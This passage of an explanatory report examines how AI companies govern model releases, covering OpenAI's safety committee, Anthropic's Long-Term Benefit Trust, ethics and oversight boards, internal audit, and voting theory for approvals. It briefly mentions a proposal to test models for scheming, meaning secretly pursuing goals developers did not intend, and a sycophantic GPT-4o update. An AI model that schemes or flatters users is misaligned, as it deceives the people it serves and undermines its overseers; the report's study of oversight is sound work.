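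The attorneys general can't refuse a model. They can check whether the nonprofit's directors are doing their duty, and Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The committee's veto is still internal, because OpenAI's own directors appoint its members, but the nonprofit must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in the nonprofit's rights. Disputes go to a San Francisco court.

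### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026. He recalled that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report. He said that the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

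Six months earlier he had refused to tell O'Brien whether the panel had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably still not know of any such case.

The testimony shows that the committee can get a release delayed, which the Deployment Safety Board apparently could not do in India. If the informal delays involved a model waiting while the committee collected data for its "final review", then the model was held until the committee responded, as it would be under an approval requirement. OpenAI appears to treat the review as necessary for a release, regardless of the contract's wording.

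Kolter didn't name the two models, and the published extracts don't include how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted changed. The delays may have happened before the October 2025 agreements, though that matters little if, as he told O'Brien, the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But he described requests, and a request that meets no resistance doesn't show what would happen if management badly wanted to go ahead. OpenAI's executives may have complied because they respect the committee's authority, or because the delays were short and did the company little harm. A case in which the committee's refusal made OpenAI lose its lead over a rival would distinguish between these explanations, but no such case is publicly known.

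### Who does the committee's work?

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's courtroom report for The Verge. He described teams for safeguards and evaluations, the Preparedness Framework, training models to follow human values, and the written rules on how models should behave. All of these people work for OpenAI, whose releases the committee reviews.

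The committee has four part-time members and, as far as Not For Private Gain could find, no staff. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to work on charitable grants and general operations, and as of September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit has no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

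Taylor's answer is reasonable about who should run laboratory tests, because a second research organisation would be expensive and duplicate much of the company's work. It is less reassuring about who checks those tests. Four busy people can read the safety teams' report and ask good questions, but they can't easily find out what it leaves out. For example, it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face incident.

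OpenAI could fix this without changing its structure. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, services and access to models that it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore have its own investigators if the board asked for them.

As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the committee blocked a model and the company released it anyway, the nonprofit would have to enforce its contract against the company, and those directors would be on both sides of the dispute. They must attend annual training on their separate duties to each organisation, which may help them notice the conflict but cannot remove it. Shareholders can also dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than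 a third of the board in any twelve months, so a director who annoys investors by favouring caution could lose her seat.

As a partial remedy, the conditions gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter who does not serve on the company's board. Not For Private Gain reported in early September that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince in July, but to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company had also not yet published the first annual public report on its mission that the agreement requires. These findings predate the deadline by several weeks, so they describe a slow start but don't establish a breach.

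The committee's remit is also vague. Its approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained what that phrase covers. The board resolution refers to both the development and deployment of models, which could include training runs and internal use, but the express power to halt concerns the "release" of models or systems. To stop engineers from using an unreleased model for their own research, the committee would have to rely on the broader wording, and OpenAI could dispute that it applies.

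### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, cannot refuse a release under its shares. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special Class T share that lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how this power grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, reports that the trust's directors are a majority of the board.

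Anthropic says the trust's job is to select directors and advise the board and management. The trustees' rights over risk reports and big advances in capability come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company can rewrite, whereas the Class T share is part of the company's charter.

If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic would release a model on Friday, and they thought it was unsafe, they could call the directors they elected and try to persuade them. If those directors agreed, the directors could ask the board to vote against the release. If they disagreed, the trust could remove them and elect others, who would then have to read the evidence, call a meeting and win a vote before Friday. The trustees would also have to work through the board to dismiss the chief executive, because they cannot do so themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points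 out.

Replacing directors is a roundabout way for the trust to stop a model. Trustees who did so during a dispute would face the same problem as OpenAI's directors in 2023, because employees and investors might side with management. The trust is better suited to slower influence. If it chooses careful directors years in advance, they may ask for better evidence, and the chief executive may plan with their objections in mind. The trust's public record consists mostly of choosing directors, so there is little evidence of how it would act in an emergency.

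The trust can also lose its majority on the board when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats in early October 2026, of which four were the trust's to fill. One of the four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted against a release and the other three had voted for it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

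The trustees also have limited rights to information. The charter entitles them to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. According to loops, this is presumably meant to give their directors time to intervene. But notice of a transfer does not cover a release, and trustees who first learn of a launch from the news have no time to intervene.

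Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, although loops inferred this for Liddell.

Anthropic's directors have looser legal duties than OpenAI's. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its purpose. A director may therefore vote for caution at shareholders' expense, but may also decide that their financial interests matter more in a particular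 case, which an OpenAI director may not do on a safety question.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's designers gave stockholders a way to override it from the start. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers behind the structure, explains that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority rises over time. The lawyers call this a failsafe. Trustees elect their own successors and answer to almost nobody, so the company would otherwise have no way to remove them if they became incompetent or pursued a private agenda.

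The same mechanism lets people with money at stake remove the body that is supposed to restrain them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this objection early on and criticized Anthropic for not disclosing the terms. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees might hesitate to upset them, but outsiders could not tell whether this was possible because Anthropic had not published the threshold.

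Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated comparison of claims with an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, found two ways to change the trust's position from late 2025. One required 85 per cent of the voting power, and the other required 75 per cent of the founders' voting shares. Outside investors would find it very hard to reach the first threshold if the founders opposed them. But Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new text that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any mechanism for dissolving the trust, loops concluded, must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

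The prospectus for the planned stock market listing makes another change by creating five classes of share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them is for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders, including the founders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
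| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of all votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders hold a single Class F share with more votes than all other shares combined on general matters, including the election of directors not chosen by the trust. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors therefore can't take over the board, even if they buy every share on offer. A hedge fund that wanted faster releases would have to persuade the founders or the trustees.

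This protects the trust from impatient investors but not from the company's own people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, whose voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. This would give them a formal say in who governs the company, which OpenAI's employees lacked in November 2023 when they got their chief executive back by threatening to leave.

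One argument for this arrangement is that the founders and many employees joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and those who have pledged their stock to charity have less to gain personally from a high share price. Insiders also know the models better than five outside trustees do, so they would be sensible people to correct a serious mistake by the trustees. But the trust's main purpose is to restrain the company when its managers are wrong, and the staff may well agree with the managers when that happens. While outside investors might want a release for the money, insiders might want it because they believe in their own safety work, and a trust they can overrule gives little protection against that.

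thezvi also doubts that the trustees would use their position to judge models. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the prospectus describes the trustees' expertise as a mixture of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. People with that background may be very good at choosing directors, which is the power they actually have.

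The balance will shift once most of the founders have left, because their Class F share and the employees' Class E shares will then expire. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI. The founders would therefore still hold their share when the hardest release decisions come up.

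## Can the powers to set rules, decide and review be separated inside a company?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust both restrain management, but management still drafts the release rules it later applies. Constitutions give these jobs to separate bodies, with a legislature that writes the law, an executive that applies it, and courts that judge whether the executive complied. An AI company could copy this by having one body write the conditions for releasing a model, another decide whether a given model meets them, and a third check whether the company followed its own rules.

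The main advantage of separating these powers is that people write the rules before they know which launches the rules will delay, so they have less reason to bend them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies the separation of powers to AI, warns that concentrating authority creates a single point of failure, while spreading it too widely can start a race to the bottom.

### What would a legislature's tools do in an AI company?

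Legislatures don't apply the law themselves, but they can control the people who do, for example by confirming their appointments. If the body that writes a company's release rules had to approve the head of release decisions, the chief executive could not simply install an ally. That body would also have to approve dismissals, or the chief executive could replace the head the first time she refused a release.

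Legislatures also grant money for limited periods. In an AI company, computing power matters as much as money, because training a model uses thousands of processors for weeks. A body that released computing power in stages could stop a training run by withholding the next allotment. It could restrict internal deployment the same way, since a model needs processors to run even if no customer uses it.

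A legislative inquiry can compel witnesses to testify, and *The Digital Gorilla* proposes independent AI oversight bodies with the same power. A company committee has no subpoena power, but the company could give it the right to read internal messages and question any employee without asking management for permission.

A supermajority override lets a legislature set aside a refusal that most of its members strongly oppose. A company's directors could have the same power over a refusal to release an AI system. If a bare majority were enough, a refusal would be little more than advice, because directors usually back the chief executive they appointed.

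*The Digital Gorilla* suggests applying sunset clauses, which some laws contain, to the authority that people give AI systems to make decisions, so that it expires unless renewed. Release approvals should also expire by default, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its launch. Safety restrictions should last until someone replaces them. Otherwise, the company could become free to do what a rule prohibited just because a committee didn't meet to renew it.

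### Who decides whether a model meets the rules?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the most detailed guide to building a separate decision-making body. An ethics board is a group a company sets up to promote ethical conduct, and overseeing model releases is one of six jobs the paper considers for it.

The board's legal form largely determines its power. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company and can get information easily, but management can disband the board and nobody can enforce its decisions. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that even this board cannot force the company to obey. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, so a company could go ahead with a release if it expected to earn more than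 the penalty.

They recommend that the board choose its own later members, and that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, which can never be the member's view on a case. The first appointments matter most. Google's external AI council included two controversial members, which led to staff petitions, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

The voting rules can matter as much as the membership. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six, but if seven attend and the rules count only those present, four are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction delays a release or lets it through depends on the default rule.

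They also suggest that directors might be allowed to override the board by the same voting majority. If this means the majority the board actually achieved, directors could reverse a narrow refusal with a narrow majority but would need to be nearly unanimous to reverse a nearly unanimous one.

Such a board would mainly see models that the company plans to release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin with external release, so outsiders get little information about models that stay inside the company. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a research organisation, proposed that companies set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board for these models.

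The team, made up of employees, tests a new model for dangerous capabilities and for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The team also restricts what the model can do. It reports to the board, which can ask for more tests. The board then decides whether staff may use the model, and writes a policy on who may use it and for what. The team switches on access only after that. The board reviews how staff use the model, with help from monitoring software that can lock out anyone who breaks the policy.

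This is a real approval gate, because nobody gets access before the board agrees. It separates testing from deciding, but the board still decides, writes the usage rules and checks compliance. If an approved use goes wrong, the board has to investigate its own decision.

Stix and colleagues suggest that the company could appoint independent experts to the board or, as models become a national security concern, that members could come from government agencies. A board of company-appointed experts is an internal veto, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be able to disband or overrule it. A board drawn from government agencies could be an external veto if the company had no say over who served.

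A board with power to halt a model also needs a clear remit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes such a board for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, and compares it to the five-member commission that regulates American nuclear reactors. The board could halt training or deployment on technical safety grounds, but it could not decide, for example, whether or how to negotiate with an adversary after a pause. The paper acknowledges that safety and strategy overlap. An executive who disliked a refusal would probably argue that the board had made a strategic decision outside its remit.

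### Who checks that the company followed its rules?

Many large companies already have a separate department for review, called internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains its place in the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is the specialists who help and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board of directors.

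When a risk officer tells the directors that a model's remaining risk is low, internal audit tells them whether to trust the method behind that conclusion. Part-time directors need this check because most of their information comes from the executives they oversee.

At an AI developer, auditors could ask whether the company had skipped tests for some capability, or whether the people who built the model were also interpreting its test results. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was keeping its promises to pause. Schuett argues that because a pause is extremely expensive, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

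Internal auditors cannot stop a release, but their findings can give directors a reason to stop it. Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. Senior managers can gain informal influence over auditors, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Companies have been slow to adopt internal audit. The highest score for it in Stelling and colleagues' comparison was 50 per cent, for Microsoft's commitment to "independent internal audit", while Anthropic and G42 scored 25 per cent for vaguer promises of independent review.

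Auditors need records to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every important decision have one named owner and a record that staff begin before anyone acts on the decision. The record covers who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still reverse course, and what happened afterwards. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through, and their name stays confidential. Anyone who overrides a warning is named publicly, so the personal risk falls on the person who wants to proceed.

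The proposed supervisors could halt certain actions from inside each laboratory. They would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent outside body, which does not yet exist. Each step would have a time limit.

The third measure Rosenbacke and colleagues propose is to publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. The outside body would define in advance what counts as a complete review, and the company would have to state in advance which checks must be complete before it takes the next step. If a company finishes a model every four months and its only review team needs six months for each, the backlog grows by two months with every model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unresolved findings that build up this way "review debt". They set no safe ratio between build time and review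 time, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it is. They also expect companies to game the numbers unless the supervisor keeps the records.

No laboratory has tested the full scheme, and the authors concede that the theories behind their measures don't prove the measures would work. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

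The Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-known separate body with binding power. It decides whether individual posts stay up. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, and the trust funds and manages the company that contracts with the board's members.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations to Meta. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. This count is generous because Meta can adopt the easy part of a recommendation and leave out the hard part.

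The Oversight Board's binding power does not extend to product launches or general policy. When Meta overhauled its fact-checking in 2025, the board could only urge it to consider "potential adverse effects", as MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports. A ruling on a post also does very little harm to Meta, whereas an AI company could lose its lead if a release were refused. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence of how a company would treat a veto over a frontier model.

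Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. It committed $130 million in 2020 and $150 million in 2022, and in 2024 promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that a further payment would secure the board's work through 2028.

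But Meta can decline to pay more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026 and signalled further cuts. It also reports that Meta told members it might stop paying after 2028. An irrevocable trust protects the board from sudden punishment, but members who want the board to survive still have a reason to keep Meta satisfied.

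Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on the board, wrote in July 2026 that AI companies should create independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. These bodies would have irrevocable funding and a defined remit with a duty to act. Their members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. The company would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice. Yoshino and Lemos also want standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as human rights law. Their experience is relevant, but they also have an interest in other companies adopting the model. According to Platformer, one option under discussion is for the board's trust to create a new entity that does similar work for other technology companies.

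### Why Axon's ethics board resigned

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts who could only advise. The board spent more than a year considering a plan to give police a Taser-armed drone. Axon had offered meaningful safeguards, but Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* records that the board voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. According to Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways*, one concern was that the drone might lead police to use force more often, and another was that they might deploy it disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised communities.

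On 2 June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other likely targets. It had never asked the board about that use. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". Nine members resigned on 6 June. Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, but Policing Project, which supported its work, counts twelve, which matches the 8–4 vote.

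MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon had paused its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. Their public opposition may have contributed to the decision, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the wider criticism. Resignation is a weak substitute for a veto because each member can resign only once, and the company then loses the critics who know its products best.

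Axon had a rule requiring it to consult its ethics board, but nobody could enforce it. The company had followed the board's advice before, most notably in 2019, when it agreed not to put facial recognition on its body cameras. That record did not predict what the company would do when its chief executive badly wanted to go ahead with a project.

### One release through a separated structure

In this invented example, a company divides its release decisions among four bodies.

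| Body | Job | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules committee (7 members) | Writes and interprets the conditions for release | 4 |
| Release panel (5 members) | Decides whether a model meets them | 4 to approve; otherwise the release waits |
| Internal audit | Checks the records and reports to the directors | None |
| Board of directors (9 members) | Can override a refusal for 14 days at a time | 6 |

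Under the committee's rule, a model must withstand 200 hours of attempts by outside testers to get its help with a biological weapon. After 150 hours, one tester succeeds. Engineers fix the flaw, and the testers complete the last 50 hours without another success. The product team argues that the model has passed.

Three of the release panel's five members support the release. The other two think the count of testing hours must start again because the fix changed the model. Approval takes four votes, so the release waits. The panel asks the rules committee what the rule means, and the committee decides by five votes to two that a fix restarts the count. At ten hours of testing a day, the new count will take another 20 days.

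A rival plans to launch within a week, so the chief executive asks the directors to override the refusal. Six of the nine agree, the minimum required. The company publishes their names and reasons and releases the model on its own servers. The testers begin the new count the same day.

Internal audit then compares the papers the directors received with the testers' notes. On day 10 it reports that the papers left out a second tester, who had got halfway to a usable answer. When the override expires on day 14, only five directors vote to renew it, so the company has to withdraw the model for at least six days, until the testers finish.

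The override exposed the public to a possibly unsafe model for two weeks, but ending it did not require a majority vote for withdrawal. If the override had been permanent, the audit report would have come too late to matter unless the directors were willing to reverse their decision.

### If one owner pays and appoints everyone, is the separation real?

The main objection is that the directors in this example appoint and pay all the other bodies and can abolish them. In a democracy, voters can elect the legislature separately from the executive, and judges can keep their posts when the government changes. In a company, every body depends on the same directors and shareholders for its existence. A chief executive with their support can get around a veto without winning an override, by waiting for a difficult panel member's term to end, cutting the panel's budget or replacing the panel with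 a friendlier one. Google's closure of its council and Meta's funding cuts show how easily a company can weaken a body it created.

The best reply is that a company cannot dismantle these protections quickly or quietly. If panel members serve staggered terms and the company can remove them only for cause, it may need years to replace a majority. If a separate legal entity holds the panel's funding and a contract makes its decisions binding, the company has to break that contract to release a model against the panel's decision. A chief executive who wants to launch soon may find it easier to finish the tests than to remove the protections.

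Separation also helps when the owner doesn't want to do anything dangerous. OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts, which could have happened without any executive wanting a sycophantic chatbot. A panel with its own authority would have had a better chance of stopping the release, and OpenAI's executives would probably have been grateful afterwards.

These protections are much weaker against an owner determined to proceed. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is least reliable when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a stop on years of work can withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. A laboratory that dismissed its supervisor to save a launch could lose its insurance and the computing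 power to run the model.

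## How many approvals should a release need?

Each approval a release needs is another chance to block it, whether the model is unsafe or safe. The release panel in the previous section's example needed four votes out of five, and Anthropic's 2025 rules required two people to agree. Economists and political scientists have studied when such requirements are worthwhile, mostly for investment projects, juries and legislatures. Their calculations also apply to AI models, but they assume that reviewers judge independently and have nothing to fear from refusing.

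### Two reviewers in series or in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising reviewers who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, the reviewers are in series, so a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, they are in parallel, so a project goes ahead if any one of them approves it.

Suppose each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, and that their errors are independent. If the reviewers work in series, both must approve the project, which happens with probability p². If they work in parallel, one reviewer sees only what the other rejected and either can approve it, so the probability is p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p). This is higher than p² for good and bad projects alike, unless p is 0 or 1. Reviews in series therefore cause fewer wrongful releases and more wrongful refusals than reviews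 in parallel.

Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of safe AI models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and that 5 per cent of models are unsafe. The table covers 2,000 models, 1,900 safe and 100 unsafe.

| Rule | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 190 | 20 |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% | 361 | 4 |
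| Either of two may approve | 99% | 36% | 19 | 36 |

Across 2,000 models, requiring a second approval prevents 16 wrongful releases and causes 171 wrongful refusals. The second approval is worth having only if a wrongful release costs more than about 10.7 times as much as a wrongful refusal. For example, if stopping a safe model costs $100 million, releasing an unsafe one would have to cost more than about $1.07 billion on average.

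Sah and Stiglitz explain the condition in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) by looking at split decisions. If two reviewers agree, both rules give the same result. If they disagree, a hierarchy rejects the project and a polyarchy accepts it. The better rule therefore depends on whether projects that divide the reviewers are, on average, worth accepting. In the example, the reviewers would split over 342 safe models and 32 unsafe ones, again a ratio of 10.7.

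The ratio depends heavily on the share of models that are unsafe, which no company knows. If 20 per cent were unsafe, a second approval would be worthwhile once a wrongful release was 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If only 1 per cent were unsafe, a wrongful release would have to be about 56 times as bad. Each further approval is also harder to justify, because earlier approvers have already refused most of the unsafe models. With 5 per cent unsafe, a third approval in series is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 48, and a fourth only if it is above 216.

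### Does a committee do better?

Sah and Stiglitz extended the theory to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). If a committee of n members needs at least k approvals, its chance of approving a project is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for every j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of n members. The table applies this formula to five independent reviewers with the same error rates as before.

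| Votes needed out of five | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Best rule if a wrongful release costs this many times a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 0.75 to 27 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.7% | 27 to 974 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | More than 974 |

The committee makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer when it requires four votes, because one member's mistake can no longer stop a safe model. Unanimity removes this advantage and is the best rule only if a wrongful release is enormously more harmful than a wrongful refusal. Sah and Stiglitz also show that the best number of votes rises when more projects are bad or when bad projects do more damage. A company should therefore require more votes for a model with dangerous capabilities than for a minor update.

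A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient. In principle, a large enough organisation of fallible reviewers could avoid errors altogether, but reviews cost money. An AI company also faces a shortage of qualified reviewers, and those it finds have often read the same test results.

### What if reviewers make the same mistakes?

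If a second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, the two together approve 85.5 per cent of safe models and 12 per cent of unsafe ones. Compared with a fully independent second reviewer, this one prevents half as many wrongful releases and causes half as many extra wrongful refusals. The ratio therefore stays at 10.7, but the company still pays for two reviewers. If the second reviewer always copies, the pair approves 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the same as one reviewer alone.

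Reviewers can miss the same faults without copying each other. Suppose half of the unsafe models a reviewer would miss have a fault that none of the company's tests measure. Every reviewer will approve those models, so at least 10 per cent of unsafe models will get through however many people sign. Requiring two approvals would let through about 11 per cent instead of 4 per cent. Requiring five would still let through 10 per cent, and would stop 41 per cent of safe models.

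OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had this kind of fault. A second committee reading the same test results would probably have approved it too, so one of the expert testers who had talked with the model would have been a more useful second reviewer.

The way a company appoints reviewers can also make their errors more alike. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz compare a system in which each manager chooses his own successor with one in which the senior manager chooses both successors. When one person makes both choices, the successors are more likely to be both competent or both incompetent. If a chief executive with poor judgement appoints every reviewer, they may all be bad choices, so a second approval will be least useful under such a chief executive, when the company most needs it.

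Reviewers may also be less careful when they know that someone else will check. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers who can choose how strict to be set a lower bar in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. A lower bar can be sensible, because each reviewer knows that the other checks the same projects. But a company that adds a second approval can't assume that the first reviewers will keep refusing as many models as before.

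### Why can unanimity backfire?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) show in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous jury can fail to protect innocent defendants if jurors think strategically. Most people expect the rule to protect them because one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction. But a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. She may therefore reason as if everyone else had already found the defendant guilty, and vote to convict even though the evidence looked weak to her.

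A reviewer on a five-member panel that must approve releases unanimously could reason in the same way. Suppose her own tests suggest that a model is unsafe. Her vote matters only if the other four approve, and if they vote according to their evidence, four approvals are strong evidence of safety:

- Before any tests, the odds that the model is safe are 19 to 1.
- Each of the four approvals multiplies the odds by 4.5, because reviewers approve 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones.
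- Her own bad result divides them by 8, because reviewers refuse 80 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones.

The odds are then about 974 to 1 that the model is safe, so she does better to approve it unless a wrongful release is more than 974 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Above that same ratio, unanimity was the best rule in the committee table. Below it, unanimity gives reviewers a reason to ignore their own evidence.

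If all five reason like this, their approvals become much weaker evidence. In a game-theoretic equilibrium, no reviewer would gain by changing only her own vote. If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a reviewer in equilibrium who gets a bad test result still approves the model about 29 per cent of the time. A panel that requires unanimity then approves 69 per cent of safe models and 1.5 per cent of unsafe ones.

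A panel that needs four votes makes fewer errors of both kinds, given the same relative weight on each. Its members have no reason to vote against their own evidence, and it approves 92 per cent of safe models and only 0.7 per cent of unsafe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer warn about this effect, in which the rule that looks strictest produces more errors of both kinds.

The effect depends on reviewers not sharing what they know before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) answers Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding mistrials and discussion among jurors to the theory. Both have counterparts in a release decision. If reviewers show each other their test results before voting, nobody has to use the others' votes to guess what they know. And if a failed vote leads to more testing, a reviewer who holds out risks delaying a good model but not losing it.

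*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. Group decisions matched the theory less well. The experiment supports the worry that reviewers will discount their own evidence, but it doesn't establish how much harm this would do on a real panel. A panel that requires unanimity can easily reduce the risk by having each member write down her findings before hearing anyone else's vote.

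### What changes once a model is running?

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is required to change the status quo. His later book, *Veto Players*, shows that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their preferences diverge. A change can succeed only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Political scientists call the set of such changes the winset, and a larger winset makes change more likely (*Veto players in presidential regimes*).

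Suppose a company's safety rules require 200 hours of outside testing, and the chief executive and a safety committee must both agree to any change. If the chief executive wants 100 hours and the committee wants 150, both prefer anything between 100 and 200 hours to the present rule. That range is the winset, and they will probably lower the requirement to somewhere within it. If the committee wants 250 hours instead, the winset is empty because no change suits both, and the requirement stays at 200 hours even though neither thinks that is right.

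*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* reports that political scientists usually think more veto players make a government better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting. Similarly, if several independent bodies had to agree to every revision of a company's safety framework, the company could not easily drop a promise to pause, but it would also be slow to tighten its rules after finding a new danger.

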